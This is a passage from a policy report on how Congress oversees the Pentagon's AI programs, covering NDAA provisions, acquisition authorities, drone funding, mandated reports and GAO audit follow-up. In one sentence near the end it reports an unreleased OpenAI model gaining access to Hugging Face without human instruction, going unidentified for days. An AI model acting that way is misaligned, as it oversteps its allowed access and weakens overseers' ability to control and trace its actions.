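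It also provided no staff and no money. Basumallik and colleagues warn that members with full schedules may pass the work to subordinates with less authority, who would produce a report that satisfies Congress and put off the hard disagreements. The arrangement expires at the end of 2027, so the committee has at most 21 months, and recruiting a dedicated staff could take up much of that time.

There are decent reasons for the design. Any definition of AGI written in 2025 would have started arguments about whether a given model met it. The committee's members control budgets and forces, so they can carry out what they agree on, which an outside commission could not. The plan depends on senior attention, which Congress cannot require by statute. In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing on the committee, and continued pressure of that sort may do more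 than the statute's wording.

Congress had already tried a broader version in December 2019, when it ordered a process for updating policy on emerging technology. The process had to work "continuously" as the department developed the technology, with continuous legal review of weapons that use it. The text, published in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), applies to technology that the Secretary determines to be "in an emerging phase of development", so the Secretary can narrow the duty by deciding that a technology has matured. Congress ordered a separate committee for advanced AI six years later, which suggests that members did not think the general process was enough.

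### Section 1513 and the price of security

Section 1513 directs the Secretary to write a security framework that protects the AI the department acquires from theft and tampering, and then to require contractors to follow it. Congress was more specific here than in the other two sections. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data and stolen models. It also covers a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. This sets a minimum that officials can check by comparing a contractor's defenses with an existing standard.

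The wording is looser on how the requirements reach contractors. The Secretary must amend the department's acquisition regulation "or take other similar action". Amending the regulation normally means publishing a draft and taking comments. A "similar action" could be an instruction to contracting officers, which outsiders might not see until it appeared in a contract. Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked for only one status update.

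The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of security against the costs of "slowing the development and deployment" of AI. By January 2026, the month after the act became law, Secretary Hegseth had written in a strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, so the sentence is not about theft, but Hegseth clearly gives speed a lot of weight.

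Congress had a fair reason to ask for a balance. A company that hosts a frontier model for the military needs far stronger defenses than a firm that sells an image-labeling tool, and one strict rule for both would drive small suppliers away. Congress could still have required the Secretary to publish the reasoning behind that balance, so that members could see which risks the department had accepted.

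### The powers that programs actually use

None of these three sections gives the department the power to buy an AI system. For research, that power comes mainly from section 4001, which covers anything "of potential interest" to the department and lists ways to carry out the work, including grants, "other transactions" and use of the department's own employees.

An ordinary federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules on competition, pricing and records. An other transaction agreement is exempt from most of those rules, so the two sides negotiate most of the terms. Under section 4022, the department can use one for a prototype if, for instance, a company that does little traditional defense work plays a significant part, or if private money covers at least a third of the cost. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, it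 can award the production deal without another competition, so the choice of a prototype can settle who supplies the finished system.

AI companies meet these conditions easily. In June 2025 the department announced a prototype agreement of this kind with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, well below the $500 million above which the defense committees get advance notice. Congress wrote the other-transaction power as an exception to ordinary contracting, but in March 2025 a memo from Hegseth made other transactions and a related commercial procedure the default for software bought through the department's fast software route, which covers much of its software.

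Section 804 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2016 created the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for weapons and other systems with two branches. Rapid prototyping is for new technology and should produce a working prototype within five years. Rapid fielding is for proven technology, with production starting within six months and fielding complete within five years. Both skip the department's usual process for approving requirements and much of its standard purchasing policy. Congress set the time limits and left the department to write the guidance on which programs qualify. A prototype has to meet "emerging military needs", and the department decides what those are.

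Congress had good reasons to create both routes. Many technology firms avoided defense work because ordinary contracts came with special accounting rules and years of delay, and software can be out of date before a conventional program delivers it. But neither route depends on what the system does. The department can use the same authority for a payroll assistant and for software that guides a drone swarm, so Congress learns little about a project's risk from knowing which authority it used.

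### How Replicator started without a statute

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years to counter China. No statute created the program, and the department did not need one because it could already research anything of potential interest, buy prototypes through other transactions and move systems into service quickly. The department put together about $500 million for fiscal year 2024, roughly $300 million of it through reprogramming, which it had also used to start the Joint AI Center in 2018.

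The lack of a statute seems to have hurt Replicator as well as its overseers. An opinion piece in Defense One (2026) blames the program's troubles on congressional criticism of its slow progress and on the lack of a permanent home or steady funding. In late 2025 the department folded Replicator into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). The group works under U.S. Special Operations Command, according to DroneXL (2026), and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials were "tight-lipped" about its progress and functions.

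For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG received for fiscal year 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Some of the increase may be a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance, some of which other offices would presumably have paid for otherwise.

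Only $1 billion of DAWG's request is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Pentagon sought the rest through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority, outside the annual bills. Reconciliation would have provided 98 percent of DAWG's money in a single vote, without the yearly funding requests that give members of Congress much of their influence over the department.

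*'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Senate appropriators doubted a second defense reconciliation bill would pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues for steady yearly increases in areas that include drones, and says "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not bring progress. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if the reconciliation bill failed. Three of the four defense committees had marked up the budget request by August, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026), so the annual process was at least giving members a chance to change it.

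Congress has started to consider legislation for a program already under way. Hegseth said in April 2026 that the Pentagon would create a command for autonomous warfare within an existing one (Novelly, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going further by "permitting the establishment" of a separate Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command. A four-star general would lead it (DefenseScoop, 2026). If the proposal becomes law, Congress will have authorized a permanent command for this work more than three years after it began, and the Pentagon will still decide whether to create it.

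### Who fills each gap

In most of these provisions, the officials who interpret the open wording run the programs that it covers.

| Provision | Open wording | Who fills the gap | Check attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 238, as amended | "appropriate ethical, legal, and other policies"; "or any successor" | An official the Secretary picks; the deputy secretary, by memo | Direct reporting line for two years, then notice only if it continued |
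| Section 1533 | "governance structures"; "ultimate use case-based risk" | The team led by the CDAO | Briefings after four milestones; sunset in 2030, then yearly reports for three years |
| Section 1535 | "appropriate human decision making"; AGI undefined | A committee of senior Pentagon leaders | One report, partly public; sunset in 2027 |
| Section 1513 | "or take other similar action" | The Secretary | One status update |
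| Section 4001 (research) | "of potential interest" | The Secretary or the head of a military department | The yearly budget |
| Section 4022 (prototypes) | "pilot or novel application of commercial technologies" | Contracting officials | Advance notice above $500 million; GAO access above $5 million, which the agency can waive |
| Middle tier of acquisition | "emerging military needs" | The department, through its own guidance | Five-year time limits; the yearly budget |

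## Do mandated reports reach Congress in time to matter?

Reports and briefings are the most common checks Congress attached to the Pentagon's AI powers. They are also politically easy to pass. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020), members who disagree about whether to grant a power may compromise by granting it and requiring the agency to report on its use. A report helps Congress only if someone reads it and it arrives while members can still change the decision it concerns.

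### How a reporting requirement works

A typical reporting requirement specifies what information Congress wants, which official must send it, who receives it, when it is due and whether the report recurs. Congress can also order the agency to publish the report or to put secret material in a classified annex. A report addressed simply to "Congress" usually goes to one committee in each chamber, and other interested committees may never see it. A classified annex lets officials write frankly about secret programs, but members cannot quote it in public.

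The Congressional Research Service's *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* explains that a reporting requirement legally binds an agency only if it is in a statute. Committees also request reports in the documents they publish alongside their bills. An agency may lawfully decline these requests, though it may comply to stay on good terms with the committee.

The Congressional Research Service found that one-time reports were the largest category of mandated reports in laws from 2017 and 2018. They suit questions whose answers will hold for a while, but a report on an AI program can be out of date within months, and the department has no duty to update it. Recurring reports, usually yearly or quarterly, let readers compare one period with the next, but they can continue long after anyone needs them unless Congress adds a sunset.

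A notice triggered by a decision can reach Congress soonest, because its deadline is tied to that decision. A 2018 law bars the Secretary of Agriculture from closing certain conservation offices without giving two committees 30 days' warning. Notice of a waiver of Directive 3000.09, by contrast, comes only after the decision. Farmers would soon complain about a closed office, but a committee that hears nothing about weapons waivers cannot tell whether there were none or the Defense Department failed to report them.

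An agency that ignores a reporting requirement usually faces no automatic consequence. Cassidy and Swick (2026) argue in *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* that Congress cannot legally enforce its requirements against an executive branch that refuses to comply, and must instead use its control of funding, its oversight powers or, in the extreme, impeachment. In practice, a committee chair who wants an overdue report writes a letter or raises it at a hearing.

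Congress can avoid this problem with a funding limitation. The NDAA for fiscal year 2018 let the Army spend no more than half of its money for upgrading M113 armored vehicles until it sent a strategy for the upgrades, which gave the Army its own reason to finish the report. According to Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, the Senate's draft of the FY27 NDAA applies a similar idea to individuals by restricting some officials' travel until they meet set objectives.

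### How many reports, and how late

Congress imposed 513 new reporting requirements on the Pentagon in fiscal year 2000 and 1,429 in fiscal year 2020, or nearly six per working day, according to department data in GAO's *Defense Management* (2022). The count includes briefings as well as written reports. It leaves out recurring reports that Congress ordered in earlier years, so the total workload was larger. However, a requirement triggered by a specific event may never produce a report.

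Officials in the department's legislative affairs office, which manages relations with Congress, told GAO that it takes three to six months to identify new reporting requirements and assign them to parts of the department. The office reads the new laws and committee documents and enters each requirement by hand into a database more than 20 years old. Congress often sets deadlines of 180 days, so a report can be almost due before the people who must write it are formally assigned to it.

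Other parts of the department work around the delay by searching the laws themselves. Officials in seven of the 11 components GAO interviewed said they could do this in days or weeks, which gave them more time to write their reports. The central office also makes mistakes. One component said the office assigned more than 90 percent of requirements correctly, while another said it disputed between a quarter and half of those it received.

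The lateness of the reports is hard to establish. Legislative affairs officials told GAO that they did not track timeliness consistently and that interest in the subject depended on who was in charge. About two-thirds of the department's active reporting requirements are triggered by events and have no fixed due date. The database also overstates some delays because the office can take a long time to close the record of a report that has already reached Congress. Congress cannot easily check for itself because the Congressional Research Service knows of no complete list of the reports agencies owe.

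It would therefore be wrong to cite a lateness rate for the Pentagon, but there is plenty of evidence that it runs its reporting process poorly. In 2018 Congress ordered the department to write a plan for improving its reports, with a cost estimate and a schedule. The legislative affairs office delivered the plan in May 2019 without either. In 2022 GAO recommended that the department consult its components about reforms, set performance goals and collect data on its progress. The department agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendations as open, and the department had not issued a revised instruction on handling reports by February 2026.

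Similar delays affect other information that Congress needs. GAO (2025) found that the Pentagon became significantly slower at commenting on draft audits between December 2022 and November 2024, which made some audits late. In its statement on the 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee acknowledged "modest improvement" in how promptly it received budget details, but complained that a request for authority to sign multiyear contracts arrived months after the budget itself.

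### Finding, reading and ending reports

Until the COVID-19 pandemic, the Pentagon delivered unclassified reports mainly on paper. Committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way to find earlier reports. An aide who cannot find last year's report will struggle to notice that this year's omits a problem or promise.

Congress addressed part of this problem in December 2022 by passing the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act in that year's NDAA. Agencies must now send their reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO) between 30 and 60 days after giving them to Congress, with limited exceptions, according to GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports*. GPO then publishes them online. The law covers only reports that a statute requires, so a report that a committee merely requested can stay unpublished (GPO, 2024). A collection of delivered reports also cannot show which ones are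 missing. Public reporting has declined in at least one area that matters for AI, as the Pentagon has ended its public reports on weapons testing, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

There is little hard evidence on how many reports anyone reads. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2014 Washington Post article, "Unrequired Reading", which predicted that many would go unread. An unread report can still do some good if writing it made officials look closely at a program, or if a committee turns to it after something goes wrong. But neither benefit justifies unlimited reports.

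Congress has tried several times to get rid of outdated reporting requirements, but without a complete list, it is hard to tell which reports duplicate others. Defining which reports to review is another obstacle. *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements*, published by the Congressional Research Service in December 2024, examined bills that would have limited the review of old requirements to "recurring" reports without defining the word. It was unclear whether that included event-triggered requirements, which are the majority of the Pentagon's active ones. Members also have little reason to spend time on this, since ending a report wins no votes and might look like giving up oversight.

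### When AI drafts the report

The Pentagon has started using AI to reduce the reporting burden. In June 2026 its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he could load the relevant papers into an AI system and get a draft of a yearly report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports this remark and an earlier one by Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary. Glassman had asked a short-staffed team to write a report with GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and said the team told him a week later that it was "the best report we've written in the past five years."

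Michael's figures allow a rough estimate of the possible savings. If each of the 1,429 requirements from fiscal year 2020 took 200 hours, they would take about 286,000 hours a year, the work of some 140 full-time employees. At five hours each, four people could do the work. This almost certainly overstates the savings, because many requirements call only for a short notice or a briefing. Even 140 employees are very few in a department of about 3.5 million. Faster drafting would matter more for small expert offices, where the people who write reports have other urgent work. For example, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office responsible for the ethical use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026.

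The main risk of using AI to draft these reports is that officials will stop examining the programs they report on. The Congressional Research Service notes that requiring an agency to submit a plan can make it pay attention to something it would otherwise neglect. An official who spends several weeks collecting test results may find that some tests never took place. An AI system working from existing papers may be unable to discover this, and a fluent draft gives the official less reason to check.

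A committee aide with too many reports to read might also use AI, asking a model for a one-page summary of a document another model wrote. Information could then pass from the Pentagon's files to a member of Congress without anyone checking it against the program. A hearing would expose the problem if members asked the responsible official questions the report did not answer, but committees cannot hold a hearing on every report.

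Neither Michael nor Glassman offered an outside assessment of quality, and the department did not respond to Rogelberg's request for comment. Reports written by people can also be evasive. An October 2026 article, *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026), describes a report to Congress that listed accomplishments while masking depleted arsenals. AI probably makes both good and empty reports easier to write. If a yearly report takes five hours to draft, officials will also find it harder to argue that quarterly updates on an AI program would be too burdensome.

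### The calendar for the FY26 act

President Trump signed the FY26 NDAA on December 18, 2025. Basumallik and colleagues compiled most of the act's AI deadlines, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) adds a further one on security policy. The main dates are these:

| Due | What the department must do | How Congress finds out |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | No notice; a report due January 31, 2027 |
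| April 1, 2026 | Set up a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated systems for trying out AI tools | Briefing due August 1, 2026 |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the team that will assess AI models | Briefing within 30 days of doing so |
| June 16, 2026 | Write a security policy for its AI systems | Report due August 31, 2026 |
| June 16, 2026 | Send an update on security rules for AI contractors | The update itself |
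| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework for assessing models | Briefing within 30 days of doing so |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing its major AI systems | Briefing within 30 days of doing so |

The first assessments can therefore come 744 days after the signing. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this schedule with that of frontier models, the most capable on the market, which are released "many times a year". If a single company replaced its best model every four months, it would release six in those 744 days. The Pentagon buys from several companies, so a framework that tested each model once would always be behind.

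The long schedule has a reasonable purpose. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress sometimes sets unrealistically short deadlines, and a rushed framework might test the wrong things. The team must also agree on standards across armed services that buy and use software differently. But Congress could have asked for a rough interim method in 2026 and a better one in 2027. As written, section 1533 does not require the department to assess any model before 2028.

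The military is already using AI heavily. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, told a House subcommittee on May 14, 2026 that the office's systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets since February in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. The most prominent, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence and helps officers choose and coordinate targets. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) reports over 50,000 Maven users, a hundred times the threshold for a "major" system. Maven would almost certainly need an assessment, but the deadline falls almost two years after the campaign began.

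Stanley was due to lead the assessment team, which the department had to set up 18 days after the hearing. He mentioned neither the team nor the Steering Committee in his written statement. The omission is weak evidence that work had stalled, since officials use such statements to promote their programs and members could have asked about the team in person. But the statement shows what the office chose to tell Congress about. In November 2026 the CDAO became the "Super Intelligence Office", and the Pentagon said the change affected only the name, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

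### Which deadlines did the department meet?

The public record offers little evidence on this question. Basumallik and colleagues looked for signs of the Steering Committee and found none as of June 30, 2026, three months after its deadline. They caution that this is not necessarily concerning, because Congress did not require the department to announce the committee to anyone. The committee may have been meeting in private or may not have existed. If it started late, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due at the end of January 2027.

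The briefings on the assessment team are a better check, but the 30 days start only when the department completes each step. If the department sets up the team four months late, the briefing also moves back four months, and Congress gets no notice that the June 1 deadline has passed. Staff who track the dates will notice, but outsiders cannot tell a missed deadline from a private meeting because a briefing leaves no public document.

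Senator Banks requested a briefing on the Steering Committee before the committee's deadline. His letter of March 3, 2026, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), gave the department 60 days, until May 2. No public reply has surfaced. The letter brought press coverage to a committee that few people had heard of and showed the department that at least one senator expected results. Basumallik and colleagues consider the letter an encouraging sign.

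Even a full answer would have told Banks little about how the Pentagon controls its own AI. Most of his six suggested topics concern China, including the state of its leading models, its security practices and how to detect secret AI development. One is whether AI could rapidly improve itself. None covers how the department would keep people in charge of advanced systems, although Congress also gave the committee that task. A statutory requirement can cover the whole subject, not only the parts that interest the member writing a letter.

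On May 13, 19 days before the deadline for the assessment team, Senator Jim Banks wrote to five other senior officials about security threats from advanced AI, including those raised by Anthropic's Mythos model (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). In August he wrote to the Treasury Secretary about incidents with models that companies had not yet released. In one, an OpenAI model gained access to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without any human instruction, and it took several days for anyone to identify the model as responsible (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Congress designed its reporting requirements before these events, so none specifically requires the Pentagon to say whether its own systems could do the same.

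The next NDAA is the obvious place to add new questions, but it is also delayed. The House narrowly passed its version in July 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version the same month to protest the Iran war, and it had not moved by late October, according to Cassidy and Swick.

### Who is there to read them?

Reports help only if Congress has people who can use them. The House and Senate Armed Services Committees accounted for about 74 percent of the Pentagon's reporting requirements in fiscal year 2020, or more than four new ones per working day. The staff who receive the reports also help write the next defense bill, prepare hearings and answer members' questions. Few of them can be specialists in machine learning, so they will spot a late report more easily than a flawed test.

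Some fixes take little effort. The two committees have started giving the Pentagon spreadsheets that list each requirement, its deadline and the office responsible, which should shorten the three to six months of sorting. Staff could also use the spreadsheets to identify overdue reports, though not to decide whether a report is correct.

Defenders of the current system can reply that Congress never relied mainly on formal reports. An aide who phones a program manager can get an answer the same day and ask follow-up questions, and officials may say things in a private briefing that they would never write in a document several offices must approve. Basumallik and colleagues similarly favor regular briefings because they suit a field where capabilities can jump unexpectedly. On this view, a late report matters little if the staff already know what it contains.

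But this channel depends on the department's willingness to talk. In October 2025, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered almost all Pentagon staff to get approval from the legislative affairs office before any official contact with Congress. The memo (Department of War, 2025) covers informal views and technical help with drafting laws as well as mandated reports. Whistleblower protections still apply, and the inspector general is exempt. A Pentagon spokesman told Axios that the review was meant to improve accuracy and would not change how or from whom Congress receives information (*Hegseth*, 2025). But program managers who need permission to talk to Congress will probably do so less often. Their requests also go through the same office that was taking up to six months to assign reports.

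Briefings can also fall short. In September 2026, senators from both parties accused a senior defense official of being opaque about the military's priorities, according to PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026). A written report may add little to what committee staff already know when officials talk freely, but when they don't, a legal deadline to report gives a committee firmer grounds to demand answers than an unreturned phone call.

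## What have GAO audits of defense AI found, and how long do the fixes take?

Committee staff who cannot judge a Pentagon report themselves can ask GAO to examine the evidence behind it. GAO's auditors can read classified files and interview officials. From February 2022 to June 2026, GAO published seven audits of how the department plans, buys and staffs AI and related technology. The department agreed, at least in part, with all 21 recommendations addressed to it. As of GAO's latest updates, it had fully carried out six of them.

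### What GAO can demand

According to an older edition of GAO's rules for dealing with agencies, GAO can evaluate a federal program when either chamber of Congress orders it, when a committee with jurisdiction asks, or when the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, decides to. The armed services committees used the reports accompanying their defense bills to request six of the seven audits. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested the other one.

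GAO starts an audit by notifying the agency and meeting with its officials. Its staff then collect documents, interview people and send the agency a draft for comment. Getting comments back can take months. For an audit of research spending, the department received the draft in September 2025 and sent its written comments in January 2026.

Federal law gives GAO a broad right to agency records. If an agency refuses to provide them, the Comptroller General can make a formal demand and eventually sue. However, the president can shield foreign intelligence records from such a suit, and the director of the White House budget office can block one by certifying that releasing certain internal papers would substantially impair the government's work. GAO has had little success in court. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO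 did not appeal.

GAO's recommendations are not binding. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, dictate budget cuts, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. An agency head must tell Congress within 180 days what the agency has done about a recommendation, but the agency may lawfully take no action. The GAO-IG Act also makes agencies publish the status of each recommendation. POGO's *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* found gaps in several of these lists. The Department of Agriculture's 75-page list appeared to leave out every recommendation the agency had completed.

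GAO decides when to close a recommendation. It uses the label "Closed – Implemented" when it judges that the agency's actions meet the recommendation's intent, even if they differ from what GAO proposed. GAO can also close a recommendation that the agency never carried out. An "open" label may be out of date because GAO changes it only after confirming what the agency did.

### Buying AI without instructions

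GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the earliest of four audits with that main title, covers AI in weapon systems. Auditors interviewed officials from more than 20 parts of the department. Most of the AI meant for combat was still in development. The projects mainly analyzed intelligence, improved uncrewed aircraft and ships, or advised commanders, for example on where to move troops.

Data was a recurring problem. A model that detects enemy submarines, for example, needs many labeled images of different submarines, which are hard to get. The department also struggled to fit AI into weapons designed without it. GAO thought it was too soon to judge the department's remedies and made no recommendations, so it had none to follow up on four years later, when Maven was helping US forces choose targets in Iran.

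The second audit of purchasing, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asked 13 private companies how they buy AI and compared their answers with the department's documents. The companies stressed, among other things, deciding early who owns the data and the intellectual property. The department had no agency-wide guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing any. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023), the department had paused work on the guidance when it created the CDAO in late 2021.

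GAO recommended that the CDAO write the guidance and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own versions. This order lets the three departments wait for the CDAO, though it is logical. In May 2025 the CDAO had a draft of part of the guidance under internal review. The Navy promised to update its rules within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and the Air Force aimed to finish by January 2026. In August 2026 GAO still listed the CDAO recommendation as partially addressed and the three departments' recommendations as open.

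Meanwhile, the department kept buying AI, awarding agreements worth up to $200 million each to four leading AI companies in July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). That audit examined 13 purchases at four agencies, using 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, as well as interviews and program documents. Four of the purchases were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army project to build shared AI infrastructure, and software to improve targeting on a new Army combat vehicle. GAO chose the 13 for variety, so its findings don't show how common a problem is.

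Officials told GAO that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. They then found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliverables they needed, and they are adding performance measures to later contracts. Army officials rejected a proposed license for the combat vehicle software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

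Other military buyers could learn from both cases, but none of the four agencies required officials to record such lessons. GAO recommended that each agency require this and share the lessons with the rest of the government. All four agreed, but all four recommendations were still open in July 2026. By the time GAO published the audit, agencies had retired three of the 13 systems, all three civilian.

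### Counting people and money

The department also has trouble identifying the people who work on AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) reported that the department had defined AI "work roles" (sets of tasks and the skills they require) but had not marked them in its personnel databases, so it could not count its AI specialists or forecast how many it would need. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for the remaining steps, set a timeline for them and make its workforce plans consistent.

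The department only partly agreed, and its objections led GAO to change the wording. MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news article on the audit, reports that GAO removed specific examples of actions from its recommendations "to provide DoD flexibility". GAO faced the same trade-off as Congress does with a catch-all clause, since the looser wording probably made agreement easier but gave GAO less to measure progress against.

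In August 2024 the department planned to code the work roles by September 2026 and finish assigning responsibility by the end of March 2027, and said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. It counts one of the three recommendations as partially addressed and two as open.

GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) covers much more than AI. It examines the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which now supervises the CDAO and is supposed to oversee technology development across the services. The department requested nearly $180 billion for research, development and testing for fiscal year 2026. Officials there estimated that their data captured only 70 to 80 percent of the services' technology projects. They usually had less than two weeks to review the services' research budgets and saw only the top-line figures.

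The office had also written 14 roadmaps for technologies it considers critical, without formal guidance on what a roadmap should contain. GAO checked them for three topics that the responsible officials must assess every year. Only three of the 14 discussed the workforce in detail, eight discussed infrastructure, and five discussed the industrial base. GAO recommended guidance for the roadmaps, yearly advice to the services on how much to invest in each technology, and service strategies that match the department's own. The department agreed, but all three recommendations were still open in March 2026.

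Congress ordered an outside study of the under secretary's role on the council that approves military requirements, with results due by the end of 2022. GAO also found that the department had not completed the study by August 2025.

### The Navy audit that stayed secret for a year

A House committee asked GAO in 2021 to review the Navy's work on autonomous vessels. The auditors began in January 2023, visited warfare centers and squadrons, and interviewed more than 200 officials. They finished a secret report in March 2025. GAO published the main findings on June 15, 2026, in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a short unclassified summary.

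GAO found that the Navy had known for over a decade that it needed to change how it develops autonomous systems, but that turnover among its leaders kept interrupting the changes. Drones and uncrewed vessels received little money because they competed for it with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy also locked in the requirements for its two largest uncrewed vessels at the start, whereas commercial companies revise theirs as they build and test. GAO recommended that the Navy manage all its autonomous systems as one portfolio, plan for more gradual development, and define who does what.

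The audit shows a risk of settling organizational questions by statute. In the fiscal year 2021 NDAA, Congress required the Navy to choose an existing program executive officer, who manages a group of purchasing programs, as its lead buyer of autonomous technology. GAO concluded that the job needed someone with more authority and asked Congress to consider lifting the restriction. Congress repealed the whole provision in the fiscal year 2026 NDAA, almost five years after enacting it. This is some support for leaving the CDAO's rank to the department, even though doing so has caused disruption.

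By the time outsiders first read about the Navy's old organization for autonomous systems, the Navy had replaced it and put those systems under a single new executive. The committees had had the classified report since March 2025, so secrecy did not keep them from acting. In June 2026 GAO still listed as open all three of its recommendations to the Navy, along with its suggestion that Congress amend a provision, even though that provision no longer existed.

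| Subject of audit | Congress asked | GAO published | Recommendations to the department | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in weapon systems | 2020 | February 2022 | None | Nothing to track |
| AI strategies and inventory | 2020 | March 2022 | 7 | 6 closed, 1 open |
| Guidance on buying AI | 2020 | June 2023 | 4 | 1 partially addressed, 3 open |
| AI workforce | 2021 | December 2023 | 3 | 1 partially addressed, 2 open |
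| Navy autonomous systems | 2021 | March 2025 (secret), June 2026 (public) | 3 | All open |
| Research oversight | 2023 | February 2026 | 3 | All open |
| AI purchases | By October 2024 | April 2026 | 1, plus 3 to other agencies | All open |

The department has had only months to respond to two of the audits published in 2026, so the three older audits with recommendations are a fairer test of its response. It has completed six of their 14 recommendations, all from a single audit.

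### One audit from request to fix

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examined the Defense Department's AI strategies, its list of AI projects and how its offices work together. It has the longest follow-up record of the seven audits.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A House committee report asks for the audit; GAO starts work in September |
| April 2021 | The Joint AI Center sends Congress a first inventory of AI projects |
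| June to October 2021 | GAO surveys officials about how their offices collaborate |
| February 2022 | GAO issues a version containing sensitive details |
| March 30, 2022 | GAO publishes the audit with seven recommendations; the department agrees with all of them |
| September 2023 | The CDAO issues common terminology for AI |
| November 2023 | The CDAO issues a new AI strategy |
| March 2024 | The CDAO sends out guidance on reviewing the strategy every year |
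| November 2024 | The CDAO gets a charter, but not the directive on who is responsible for what |
| August 2025 | The department moves the CDAO and orders an update of the charter |
| September 2025 | The CDAO confirms that the department has dropped a platform GAO had asked it to plan for |
| August 2026 | Officials expect to finish the charter and directive by April 2027 |

GAO compared nine strategies and plans with ten characteristics it expects of a comprehensive strategy. All nine set out goals, and six fully covered ethical values. None fully covered the risks of adopting AI, and five did not address them at all. None fully described the money and other resources required. GAO also surveyed 61 people in 39 organizations, and 54 replied.

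A more basic problem was that the inventory Congress ordered and received left out classified projects, which the public had no other way to find out about. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) adds that the inventory omitted projects paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because the department could not yet track AI spending in that detail. The list included 215 Navy projects, only about 39 of them funded as purchases, and 80 Air Force projects.

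The first fixes took about a year and a half. In November 2023, when the new strategy came out, a GAO director said that all seven recommendations were still open, according to DefenseScoop's *Government watchdog prepares to assess Pentagon's revamped AI strategy* (2023). The terminology memo had come out two months earlier. GAO later closed four recommendations based on the memo, the strategy and the 2024 guidance.

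The other two closures are less convincing. GAO had asked for a plan for completing the inventory. The department supplied one after the White House budget office requested it under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and GAO judged that this met the intent of its recommendation. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, so the plan may no longer be in effect. GAO did not say in its closing note whether the department still follows it.

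GAO had also recommended a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform where military users could develop AI. By January 2023 the department had merged key parts of the platform into Advana, its data analytics system, and given GAO a roadmap. In September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the department had stopped supporting the platform and adopted alternatives. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

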